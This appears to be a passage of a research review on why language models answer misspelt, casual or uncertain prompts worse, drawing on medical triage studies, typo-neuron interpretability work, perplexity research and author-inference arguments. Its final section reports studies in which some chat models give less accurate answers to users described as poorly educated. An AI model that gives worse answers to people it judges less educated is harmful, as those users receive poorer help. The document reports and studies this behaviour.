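In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on gentler rewrites and recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. The colourful versions added only a few words such as "really" or "very", and the uncertain versions added a few such as "maybe". The researchers took the majority vote of three physicians on the original message as the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on posts from the Reddit forum, averaged over the three questions.

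| | Original | Colourful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

GPT-4o performed as well as the physicians on the original posts, but its performance fell twice as much as theirs under colourful language. The performance of Llama-3.3-70B and MedGemma, Google's open medical model, fell about as much as the physicians' did. The physicians' drop is probably overstated, because their own votes helped decide the correct answers for the original posts, while on the altered posts they had to match the votes of an earlier panel.

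The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority gave the same advice on both versions, which removes many rewrites that changed the medical picture. Averaged over the gender and tone changes, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on these cases, Llama's by 3.5, Qwen's by 13.0 and DeepSeek's by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases by their agreement keeps that change close to zero. These results are better evidence than MedPerturb's that some models react to wording that doctors ignore. The study again left out typos, so it doesn't show whether spelling has the same effect.

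The errors also mostly went in the opposite direction from those in the first study. The models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altered wording often increased this. For a patient with stomach pain after a spicy lunch, none of the five models suggested a test until the message included "possibly spicy" and "I might have", when all five did. For a cancer patient with pain when swallowing, four models stopped recommending a visit or tests when the message asked whether the pain was "likely" a side effect. The majority opinion among the physicians did not change in either case. Uncertain wording pushed the same models towards too much care for one patient and too little for the other, so it is hard to explain the changes by a fixed judgement of patients who sound uncertain.

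### Typos in other medical tasks

Typos and similar errors moderately reduced performance in tests that used medical text for purposes other than giving advice. Joshi and colleagues added typos, replaced words with soundalikes or deleted words in three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about a medical note. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model for medical text. Performance changed by less than 5% in 56% of the 270 comparisons, fell by 5% to 50% in 39% of them, and fell by more than half in 6%.

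In a summary of 72 comparisons, typos never caused a drop of more than half, but deleted words did in 4 of 24. This fits results outside medicine, where lost information usually did more harm than poor spelling.

Damaged text can even improve a model's score if the damage hides a misleading word. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a tumour. When the researchers altered key terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model chose the expected label, though a doctor might say both labels were reasonable.

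Earlier work also found that small spelling errors do little harm. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4's score on clinical questions stayed at 0.84 out of 1 after three letter-level changes. Spelling may matter more when a patient mixes languages. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports that, in a respiratory screening programme in India, MedGemma sent every English conversation to the right place but was less reliable when users mixed Hindi and English, as many do on WhatsApp.

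### Lay wording and newer models

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent commercial models of any of these medical studies. The researchers wrote 60 low-risk health questions, such as one about the age limits for the HPV vaccine and how it protects people, and varied three features separately: English or Chinese, formal or colloquial style, and high or low health literacy. The high-literacy versions used medical terms and a clear structure, while the low-literacy versions used plainer and looser wording. Combined with different openings and framings, these variations produced 4,320 prompts, which the researchers gave to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B.

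GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for missing medical substance, where higher is worse. Its scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample. The five models tested answered every question and added almost no disclaimers. Low-literacy wording raised the score by 0.12 points, with an increase for all five models. Colloquial style made no difference to that score and slightly improved the practical advice. Two medically trained reviewers read 230 answers and found no factual errors.

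The effect of low-literacy wording is therefore real but small. It is similar in size to the effects of prompt fluency that Zhou and colleagues found on a five-point scale, and much smaller than the 0.65-point gap between Llama and GPT-5.4. Separating style from literacy suggests that lacking the right terms makes answers slightly worse, while sounding casual does not.

Part of that loss may come from the question itself. The high-literacy prompts contained more medical terms and clearer context, so they may have been more precise requests for the mechanism or threshold that the scoring checklist required. A model may also infer that the reader is unfamiliar with medicine and shorten its explanation. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) identifies a simpler risk, that models may misinterpret important details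 when patients describe symptoms in everyday language.

Xu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to keep the medical content the same for every user and adapt only the style. It improved Claude's average score for missing substance by 8% and Qwen's by 6%, but made DeepSeek's slightly worse. These averages combine all the wordings, so they don't show whether the gap between high- and low-literacy users narrowed.

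## What happens inside a model when it reads damaged text?

A typo usually breaks a word into two or more unrelated tokens, and the model has to recover the intended word from those pieces and the rest of the sentence. Researchers looking inside one small model could find the intended word for about four in ten misspelt words, at the point in the model where this worked best. Larger models generally cope better. Misreading can worsen an answer without the model judging the writer, because a model that fails to recover a key word is in effect answering a different or vaguer question. The misreading explanation also holds that unusual wording does harm even when every word is legible, but the evidence for this is weaker.

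### One wrong letter, different tokens

A language model receives tokens, not letters, and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, for each one. The main example in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) is "young", which is a single token. A stray "e" before the last letter turns it into "youneg", which is split into two tokens, "you" and "neg". The misspelling keeps all five original letters in order, but the model now starts from the vectors for a pronoun and a word fragment.

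GPT-3.5 has a single token for "happy" but splits "hapyp" into "hap" and "yp", according to the blog post *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5*. A person can fix the typo by swapping the last two letters, but no reordering of the two tokens spells "happy", so the model must have learned in some other way that this pair can stand for "happy".

Splitting a word into more tokens can make a model somewhat less accurate even when the word is spelled correctly. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, complete "The capital of [country] is". The model was right 95% of the time when the country's name was one token, and 88% when they split the same name into two.

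### How the layers rebuild a word

A model passes its vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B). In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Information only moves forward through the text, so the model can combine all the pieces of a word only at the last piece.

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the point where this happens. They took words that have their own token, cut each into two to five pieces, and gave the model the pieces after 100 tokens of the original text. After every layer, they checked which word in the model's vocabulary had a vector closest to the model's vector at the last piece. Around the middle layers, it was the original word more than 80% of the time.

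They then misspelt the words by swapping two letters, dropping one or adding one. The best layer gave the original word only about 40% of the time, and 66% of the words appeared in at least one layer, compared with 93% of the correctly spelt ones. Wrong letters do much more harm than extra pieces alone. The 40% may understate what the model recovers, because the model could represent a word's meaning without matching that word's vector exactly.

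The rebuilding affects the answers too. Kaplan and colleagues found the few feed-forward updates that carried the whole country name and deleted them. Accuracy on capitals fell from 88% to 41%, but only to 74% when they deleted the same number of updates at random.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces how Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of a split word. The model's later layers treat "po" and "or" almost like the whole word "poor", but they do not treat "err" and "or" like "error". Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the second layer's attention heads at the token "or" from the first case into the second. The later layers then represented "poor", although the text still contained "err" and "or". Over 6,409 such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between the failed and the successful reading. The attention heads pass on which piece came before, and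 the feed-forward network combines that with the last piece.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all 12 models they tested, and in most of them the steps happened in the early layers. Words split into more pieces took more layers to rebuild. Llama 2 7B had mostly rebuilt two-piece words within the first three layers, while six-piece words took about seven.

Where a word is split also matters. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model treats it much like the whole word and predicts similar next words. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". This may explain why one typo can be harmless while another, with just as many wrong letters, can stop the model from recognising the word. But Busigin and Pinter used only correctly spelt words that have a token of their own, so they did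 not test typos directly.

### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues searched ten open models, from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, for the parts that deal with typos. They gave each model dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and had it name the word, in this case "cygnet". The task tests vocabulary and needs little reasoning, so a wrong answer probably comes from misreading the definition. For each model, they kept 5,000 definitions (1,000 for the Llama models) that it answered correctly.

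The researchers then inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most for the answer. They found that word by measuring how strongly each token influenced the prediction. Since a typo changes both the spelling and the number of tokens, they also made a correctly spelt control version with the same number of tokens as the misspelt one.

| Version | Definition | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
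| Clean | a young swan | a / young / swan |
| Typo | a youneg swan | a / you / neg / swan |
| Split | a young swan | a / y / oung / swan |

Next, they measured the neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward networks. For each neuron n and each version of the definitions, they calculated the average activation s, which is how strongly the neuron responds, at the altered word and at the point where the model is about to answer. The neuron's score is

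Δₙ = sₙ(typo) − max[sₙ(clean), sₙ(split)].

Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on misspelt text, 0.2 on clean text and 0.8 on split text. Its score is only 0.1, because it responds to almost any word that is split into pieces. If it averaged 0.3 on split text instead, its score would be 0.6, because it would be responding to the misspelling itself. Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons".

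To test whether the models need these neurons, the researchers set the neurons' output to zero and repeated the task, a method called ablation. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons. For the Gemma models, they chose the typo neurons using 100 definitions and tested on the other 4,900. The table gives accuracy with all neurons working, with random neurons off, and with typo neurons off.

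| Model | Misspelt: all / random off / typo off | Clean: all / random off / typo off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86 / 87 / 73% | 100 / 98 / 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 / 96 / 90% | 100 / 99 / 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95 / 94 / 91% | 100 / 98 / 96% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69 / 61 / 46% | 100 / 91 / 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96 / 96 / 85% | 100 / 99 / 93% |

The clean scores start at 100% because the researchers kept only definitions that each model could answer. Removing the typo neurons clearly reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, but it did so on clean text too. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 14 points lower than with random neurons removed, on both misspelt and clean definitions. The larger Gemma models also lost about equally on both. Qwen 2.5 32B is a partial exception, losing 11 points on misspelt text and 6 on clean text. If these neurons only repaired typos, removing them would hardly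 have affected accuracy on clean text. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they also help with grammar and word structure in general.

A typo mostly affected larger models less. One typo reduced Llama 3.2 1B's score to 69%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still scored 94%. Removing the typo neurons also did less harm in the larger Gemma models.

The study's score finds neurons that react to typos, but it cannot separate those that repair the word from those that the typo merely disturbs. The researchers also ran each experiment only once. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off random neurons raised accuracy on misspelt text by 3 points, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise.

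The positions of the typo neurons may indicate how models repair typos. Gemma has many in its early layers, Llama and Qwen have more in their late layers, and all three families have many in the middle. When the Gemma models answered correctly despite a typo, more of the neurons that responded were in the early-middle layers. Earlier research links those layers to the wider context, so Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the models repair typos partly by using the rest of the sentence. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the neurons' positions and did not test it by varying the sentence.

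Their search for attention heads that specialise in typos was less successful. The heads that reacted to typos tended to spread their attention widely over the text. But in Gemma 2 27B, accuracy on misspelt text was 67% with these heads switched off and 33% with random heads switched off. The typo heads therefore seem less important than other heads, at least in that model.

### Legible but unfamiliar text

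A model might recover every word and still answer worse because the wording is unlike its training data, which is the distribution shift part of the misreading explanation. Researchers rarely have access to the training data, so they use perplexity to measure how unexpected a text is to the model. Lin and colleagues used it in their dialect study, and their formula can be rewritten as

PP = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

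where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i of n.

Suppose a model gives the tokens "a", "young" and "swan" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.004. Their product is 0.000008, its cube root is 0.02, and the perplexity is 1/0.02 = 50. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

The misspelt version has four tokens: "a", "you", "neg" and "swan". Suppose their probabilities are 0.1, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0016. "Swan" is now less likely because the damaged word no longer helps to predict it. The product is 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, its fourth root is 0.002, and the perplexity is 500.

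One typo raised the perplexity of this short phrase tenfold. If the phrase were part of a 20-token question with a perplexity of 50, the same typo would raise the question's perplexity only to about 78. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes how to avoid this dilution by recording perplexity token by token and checking how much of the difference between two prompts comes from the key words.

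Researchers disagree about whether low perplexity leads to better answers. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that a prompt works better the more familiar its language is to the model. They tested three sizes of Meta's OPT and the multilingual model Bloom, all base models of the time, with roughly 100 to 180 wordings of the instruction for each task. When sorting news articles by topic, the largest OPT model scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

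On that task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so more likely prompts strongly tended to score higher. The pattern was weaker on most other tasks and did not hold for sorting film reviews. Choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity raised average accuracy by about 2 points over prompts that people wrote, though Bloom lost 12.5 points on the news task. Format may explain part of the effect, since in word translation, prompts with quotation marks around the words had both lower perplexity and better scores.

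Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, ran a more controlled test and found no consistent link between the probability a model assigns to a prompt and the accuracy of its answers. They wrote 550 prompts by hand that differed in one respect at a time, such as tense, active or passive voice, or choice of synonym. They tested five models, including two trained to follow instructions, on six datasets. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, more probable prompts did significantly better in six and significantly worse in nine. Word frequency, ambiguity and prompt length did not predict accuracy consistently either. One model classified film reviews correctly 92.9% of the time when the prompt asked about a "movie appraisal", compared with 88.8% for the much more common "movie review".

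The two studies got opposite results even when they tested the same model, the 30-billion-parameter OPT, on the same film reviews. Gonen and colleagues found that likelier prompts did slightly worse, with a rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy of 0.22, while Leidinger and colleagues found that they did better, with a correlation of −0.37. The link seems to depend on which prompts the researchers compare. Gonen and colleagues used loose paraphrases, which can differ in clarity as well as familiarity, whereas Leidinger and colleagues changed a single grammatical feature or word. Both used fluent prompts, so neither study shows how much the higher perplexity of misspelt text matters.

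Later work has not settled the dispute. Wang and Shi tested models on logic questions in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025), and they broadly agree with Gonen and colleagues that models do better on likelier text. But perplexity did not reliably predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, because the form of the argument also mattered. Llama 3 70B scored 84% on arguments about what may be true and 55% on arguments about what must be true. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on every task tested, but it measured the perplexity of the model's own reasoning steps, not of the user's question.

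A test on newer models shows that an unexpected word can reduce accuracy even when it is spelled correctly. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (*Prompt PerturbAItions*, 2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions and measured the accuracy of two commercial models. Some words were polite, some were insults, and some were random, such as "banana".

| Added word | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
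|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 59.1% |
| Polite | 63.3% | 59.9% |
| Random | 60.3% | 45.9% |
| Strong profanity | 62.0% | 46.9% |

Random words did slightly more harm than profanity in both models. A stray "banana" reveals little about the writer's education or mood, so distribution shift explains this result better than a reaction to rudeness. But the researchers made the models answer with a single token. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from chance. Ordinary chatbots answer at length, so the single-token results probably overstate the harm their users would see.

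### What misreading predicts

If misreading causes the drop, typos in words that the question depends on should do more harm than typos elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues found this in maths problems when they compared typos in a needed passage with typos in an irrelevant sentence. Errors that break up familiar tokens should also do more harm than clumsy phrasing made of whole words, as Schmidtová and colleagues found in translation instructions.

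Context should reduce the harm from a typo, because it gives the model other ways to identify the word. The blog post on GPT-3.5 tested this by taking everyday common-sense questions that the model had answered correctly and misspelling the key word in each, with typos of varying severity. The model still got 88.8% right. It did better when the rest of the question made the key word easy to predict, and worse when more of the word's letters were wrong.

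Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, gave three small open models questions with typos in 10% or 25% of the words. Accuracy fell sharply when the models answered from memory, but mostly recovered when they also received documents containing the answer, especially at the 10% rate. This fits the prediction, although the documents may also have let a model find the answer without fully understanding the question.

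Larger models should lose less accuracy, because they are better at recovering damaged words. The definition task supports this, but the benchmark tests in the section on spelling mistakes gave mixed results. One possible reason is that exam questions also require reasoning, so a larger model may recover more words and still lose points on long problems.

Finally, if misreading causes the errors, correcting the text should restore the answer. In the GPT-3.5 test, having the model correct the question before answering it raised accuracy from 88.8% to 92.0%, removing 28% of the errors. Correction helped most when the typos were mild or the context was clear. With severe typos, the model sometimes chose the wrong word, which changed the question. Zhu and colleagues had even less success with correction, probably in part for the same reason. A failed correction is weak evidence against misreading,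 because the program that corrects the text can misread it too.

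## Why would a model that predicts text answer a careless writer worse?

A base model may answer a careless question worse because, in the text it learned to predict, careless writing tends to come with more mistakes. The best evidence comes from code, where models write faulty programs more often after reading faulty ones. Tests with misspelt prose are scarce and indirect. The argument is weaker for chat models, because the assistant is meant to be a different speaker from the user who made the typos.

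### Guessing who wrote the text

The writer Gwern Branwen, in notes on OpenAI's GPT-3 that date from 2020 onwards, advised users to avoid typos "lest GPT-3 infer the author is an idiot" and quite sensibly predict more idiotic text. The remark was an aside about a text-adventure game whose model had learned from badly written stories, and whose players seemed to need a careful opening to get good prose out of it. The prediction is sensible because a forum post that starts with many spelling errors will probably contain more of them, and a base model's task is to predict how a text continues.

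Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote the text, and that these inferences shape what it writes. Andreas demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its writers believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 of their articles, each ten statements long, without labels showing who wrote what. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of writer from the network's internal state 98% of the time. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type of writer, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

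Real models do this less cleanly, and Andreas stresses that they form only narrow, partial estimates. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that this affects how models answer questions, because training rewards realistic text whether or not it is true, and realistic people are often wrong. The essay adds that a more skilled model still has this problem, since "being smarter does not make you unable to predict stupid systems".

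The apparent author of a text can change how often a model answers truthfully. Andreas describes a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions. But the professor's prompt also stated that the aim was to be truthful, which is a far stronger signal than a typo.

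### The argument in numbers

The argument can be written as a formula. A model that predicts well should give an answer the probability

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(type | prompt) × P(answer | type, prompt),

where the sum runs over the types of people who might have written the text. The first factor is how likely each type is, given the prompt, and the second is how likely that type is to give the answer.

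Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two types.

| | Careful writers | Careless writers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all authors | 70% | 30% |
| Give the right answer | 90% | 50% |
| Make typos in their prompts | 5% | 40% |

Of 1,000 prompts, careful writers produce 700, of which 35 contain typos. Careless writers produce 300, of which 120 contain typos. So 120 of the 155 misspelt prompts, or 77%, come from careless writers, and the expected accuracy after a misspelt prompt is

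(35 × 90% + 120 × 50%) / 155 = 59.0%.

The 845 clean prompts come from 665 careful and 180 careless writers, which gives

(665 × 90% + 180 × 50%) / 845 = 81.5%.

A single typo lowers the score here by 22.5 points, although the model still interprets the question perfectly and is as able to answer it as before. Most of that gap comes from the typo pulling the score below the 78% average over all prompts, because a clean prompt raises it only slightly above that average.

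The size of the penalty depends on how well typos distinguish careful writers from careless ones. If careful writers made typos in 20% of their prompts, the gap would shrink to about 9 points. Typos by experts in a hurry therefore reduce the penalty for everyone else who makes them, as long as the training data includes enough of the experts' hasty writing.

The formula also overstates the loss for a model that always gives its most probable answer. At 59%, the right answer is still the most probable, so the typo would change nothing on this question. A typo could change the answer where many careless writers make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of careful writers answer correctly and 30% repeat a myth, while 20% of careless writers answer correctly and 70% repeat the myth. The right answer would then lead the myth by 51% to 39% after a clean prompt, but trail it by 29% to 61% after a misspelt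 one. If author inference causes the drops, they should be largest on questions with a common wrong answer.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that one person writes both the question and the answer. That holds for a quiz or a textbook exercise, but on a forum someone else replies, and experts often answer badly spelt questions well. In that case, a typo would lower the expected quality of the reply only if careless questions tend to appear in places where the replies are also poor.

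### Errors in computer code

Code is a convenient place to look for the effect, because software can check it for mistakes automatically. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) took 100,000 Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. They gave CodeGen, a family of code-writing models, each file up to the start of a function and had the model write the function ten times. An error checker then examined the existing code and the new function. The table gives the results for the version with 2 billion parameters.

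| Type of error | How often the model made it when the existing code had the same type | Compared with code without that type | Share of the model's errors that followed the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name used but never defined | 26.3% | 8 times as often | 26% |
| Variable created but never used | 14.1% | 8 times | 9% |
| Name redefined before any use | 2.4% | 21 times | 22% |
| Local variable used before it has a value | 7.0% | 109 times | 1% |
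| Text marked for inserting values, with none to insert | 20.6% | 216 times | 35% |

The ratios are largest for errors that the model otherwise almost never made. For example, needlessly marked text rose from about 0.1% of functions to 20.6%. Most of the model's errors still appeared where the existing code had no error of that type (last column).

These are correlations in real files, since Ding and colleagues did not insert any errors. Some files can trigger the same error in both the human's code and the model's, for example because they rely on names defined elsewhere. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model was picking up patterns from its prompt, which is known as in-context learning. They report only whether one type of error was followed by more of the same type. A careless author would make other types of error too, so the figures fit copying at least as well as they fit author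 inference. Many competent programmers might also have the harmless habit of marking text needlessly.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a controlled experiment that OpenAI ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code. The researchers wrote a subtly faulty solution to each of 30 short programming problems. Before each of 158 test problems, they placed three other problems with correct solutions, three with faulty solutions, or none. The test problem itself stayed the same.

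Codex wrote fewer working programs after the faulty examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. The mixture formula predicts this, since good examples are evidence of a good author, although they also show the model what a solution should look like.

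Misreading explains these results poorly, because the problem to be solved was intact and a larger model should be harder to confuse. The researchers considered whether the faulty examples were so unlike the training data that they threw the model off. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of such mistakes, including loops that run once too often and single-character slips. Author inference predicts that the gap would grow with model size, since a better predictor should make better use of evidence about the writer. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classes the result as unwanted imitation. It also reports that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after faulty examples, though they fell further short of their own best performance.

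A model may also write buggy code because it memorised bugs in its training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports that StarCoder2, another family of code models, tended to reproduce known bugs rather than their fixes, even where the fixes were more common in the training data. The models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters did so about equally. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) raises the same risk, that a model memorises the faulty version of a program that was later fixed. A model would reproduce a memorised bug regardless of who seemed to be writing. But memory cannot explain the Codex result, because the test problems were the same in every condition and only the examples before them differed. It probably explains little of the CodeGen result either, since the files came from projects that started after the model's training data ended, though new projects sometimes contain old code.

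*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on finishing programs whose opening lines would cause an error unless the rest of the code accounted for them. The models did badly, but a careful and competent programmer could also miss the problem, so the result doesn't necessarily show that models imitate careless writers. A typo in a question can likewise harm the answer without revealing anything about the writer.

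### Inference or copying

Copying and author inference would both lead a model to make more mistakes after a prompt that contains them. When answering a misspelt question, a model that only copies would misspell words but get the facts right, while a model that infers a careless author would also get more facts wrong. A useful test is therefore whether one kind of error in the prompt leads to other kinds in the answer.

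The Codex experiment comes closer to such a test than the CodeGen study does. The faulty examples solved other problems, so Codex could not simply repeat their faulty lines, and something more general must have carried over. But the researchers measured only whether the new programs worked, not whether the new bugs resembled the old ones. Codex may also have inferred from three almost-right solutions in a row that the task was to write almost-right solutions, without estimating who wrote the examples.

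Grammar experiments give some evidence that a model both estimates how well the writer writes and copies earlier text. A language model normally assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) reports that this preference weakened sharply when ungrammatical sentences came first, and weakened further as their number grew. The effect was stronger in larger models, as with Codex, and when the earlier sentences were of the same kind as the one being tested. A general estimate that the writer has poor grammar should apply to every kind of sentence, so the extra effect of similar sentences looks like copying.

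The TruthfulQA result is harder to describe as copying, because the conspiracy theories in the prompt were on different topics from the questions. The model may still have copied something abstract, such as a preference for sensational answers. In that case, the two explanations start to overlap, because a model that predicts many kinds of error after seeing one kind is in effect estimating how careful the writer is, even if nothing inside it represents a person.

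### Evidence from prose

Base models usually write with fewer errors than people do, so they don't simply match the error rate of the text before them. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that text by GPT-2 contained far fewer typos than comparable human text, and most of those were spacing or punctuation errors. The paper suggests that people make more typos because they type letter by letter, while the model writes in whole words or parts of words. In *CoAuthor* (2022), people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, and the model's sentences had fewer spelling and grammar errors than the writers' own.

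These results are consistent with author inference, because a model can write more cleanly than its human partner and still write worse for a careless partner than for a careful one. Testing that requires giving a model clean and untidy versions of the same passage, which neither study did.

*Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (2024) comes closer, because it compares continuations by two small models with real texts in Galician, a language of north-western Spain. The real texts contained many faults of form, nearly all in punctuation. One model carried these over and added more, with faults in 41% of its continuations, while the other wrote cleaner text than the originals. The researchers judged only 60 samples per model. None of the real texts with faults of form had spelling or grammar mistakes, so the study cannot show how the models respond to typos.

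The most suggestive example is an informal comparison in the blog post *GPT-3* (2020) of stories that GPT-3 wrote after different introductions. One introduction began "Here is an award winning short story", and another announced a short story from fanfiction.net, a site where amateurs publish fiction. The fanfiction stories had plainer prose and more spelling and grammar mistakes. Their introduction contained no mistakes to copy, so GPT-3 must have associated the site with a certain standard of writing. Here the model predicted errors from the source, but for typos to make an answer worse, a model has to infer the kind of writer or website from the errors, and then predict what such a writer would get wrong.

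GPT-3 could plausibly copy both a writer's poor spelling and their unreliability with facts, since models pick up other traits of a writer without any instruction. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research, notes that models naturally continue a text in keeping with the personality and politics it shows. But none of these prose studies gave a base model the same passage with and without typos, then checked the facts and the spelling of its continuation separately. In the multilingual typo study by Zhao and colleagues, base models were less accurate on misspelt questions than on clean ones, but misreading the questions would explain that loss just as well.

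### When the assistant is a different speaker

In a chat, typos are evidence about the user, but the assistant writes the answer. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains, in the terms of janus's essay, that a base model can play any character the text calls for. Post-training teaches it to play one character nearly all the time, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. If that training works perfectly, the assistant's competence is fixed before the user writes anything. The types in the mixture formula are then types of assistant, and the competent one has a probability of almost 1 after any prompt.

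However, training may still leave some probability that the model answers as a poor assistant. Suppose a competent assistant is right 90% of the time and a poor one 50%, as with the two types of writer. If the probability of the competent one is 99% after a clean prompt and 95% after a misspelt one, accuracy falls from 89.6% to 88.0%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a small change in probability could lower accuracy by a point or two. Many of the measured losses from light typos are about that large, so the size of a drop can't show whether the model inferred a careless author or misread the prompt.

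Whether a model matches the quality of its answer to the quality of the user's writing depends on what its training covers. If the example dialogues pair tidy questions with good answers and include few untidy questions, the model never learns that the assistant stays competent when the user writes badly. It may then fall back on its original training data, in which poor questions and poor replies may often appear together. This is more plausible if post-training mainly teaches format and style, as an influential view holds. Training on misspelt questions with good answers, as the developers of the Arabic model Jais 3 did, should break the link directly. Rewarding correct answers should also break it, provided that some of the questions are untidy. Raters could also create a new link if they preferred simpler replies when the question was simply worded.

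The assistant's own words should weaken the effect further. As Andreas points out, the author a model assumes can change as it writes, because every token it adds is new evidence. In the earlier example, careless writers were 3.4 times as likely as careful ones after a misspelt prompt. If the answer then opens with a sentence that a careful writer is five times as likely to produce, the probability of a careful writer rises to 59%, and the expected accuracy for the rest of the answer recovers from 59% to 74%. Chat models write tidily from the first sentence, so any effect of the user's typos on the assumed author should fade in long answers. It should be strongest when the model replies with a single letter or word, as many benchmarks but few users require.

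Anthropic's advice to customers implies that the effect persists in chat models. In a tutorial quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company recommends removing typos from prompts. It describes Claude as "more likely to make mistakes when you make mistakes" and connects this with the model's origins as a raw text-prediction tool. Anthropic has unusual access to its own models, which gives the advice some weight. But the quoted passage dates from 2024 and includes no measurements, and a company could reasonably recommend tidy prompts even if text prediction weren't the cause.

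If base models lost accuracy mostly because they inferred a careless author, and assistant training removed that effect, chat models should lose much less accuracy to typos. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, chat models often lost at least as much as base models. Either the effect survived the training, or most of the loss came from misreading the prompt from the start. Misreading seems more likely, because those tests used heavy typos, which obscure words.

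A chat model could also give worse answers because of what it infers about the user, even if it isn't confused about who is speaking. If it guesses from someone's spelling that they want a simple explanation, the simpler answer could leave out something they need or give them a popular myth instead of the facts. Typos are weak evidence of someone's education, so the experiments that test this most directly tell the model the user's education.

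## Do chat models give worse answers to users they take to be less educated?

Some chat models give worse answers when the prompt describes the user as poorly educated. In the main study, which tested models from 2023 and 2024, Claude 3 Opus got fewer questions right for such users, while GPT-4 showed no significant difference when only the user's stated education changed. Models can also guess things about a person from a conversation, but they can be confident in wrong guesses. None of these studies shows that a few typos cause the same drop in accuracy.

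For a model to give worse answers to users it takes to be less educated, it has to estimate how educated a user is, and that estimate has to change what it writes. Most researchers have studied these two steps separately.

### Guessing age from style

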